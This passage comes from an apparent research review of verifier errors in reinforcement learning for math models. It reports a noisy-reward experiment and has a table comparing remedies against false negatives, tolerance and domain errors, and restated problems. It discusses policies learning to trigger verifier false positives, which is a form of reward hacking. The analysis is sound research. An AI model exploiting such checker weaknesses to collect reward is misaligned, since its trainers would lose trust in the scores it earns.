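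Cai and colleagues tested one departure from the assumption. They set the false negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false positive rate to 20%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without correction and rose to 31.9 with the forward correction. But the false positives were effectively random, so the policy could not learn to trigger them. According to Gupta and Joshi, no study has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

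### The remedies compared

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defense against exploitable false positives during training, and each covered one task or a few models. In the table, a "form check" rejects answers that contain an integral sign or another forbidden symbol.

| Remedy | False negatives | Tolerance errors | Domain errors | Restated problems | Main cost | Tested in training? |
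|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer answers | Removes most | Removes, if compared exactly | Removes most | Removes | Excludes many kinds of answer; different answers can share an integer | Yes |
| Exact and interval arithmetic | Removes some | Removes | Removes most, given a domain | No effect, or worse | Someone must store domains and rounding rules | No |
| Formal proof | May add some | Removes | Depends on the formal statement | Depends on the formal statement | Proof search and translation | Only without reference answers |
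| Second checker for rejections | Removes many | No effect | No effect | May add some | New false positives | Yes |
| HERO | Softens | No effect | No effect | No effect | Running a reward model | Yes |
| Large model judge alone | Removes many | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One model call per answer | Yes |
| Gradient correction | Offsets on average | No effect | No effect | No effect | Estimating error rates | Yes, but not against exploitable errors |
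| Form check | May add some | No effect | No effect | Removes most | Choosing the forbidden symbols | Used in *LADDER*, without a comparison |
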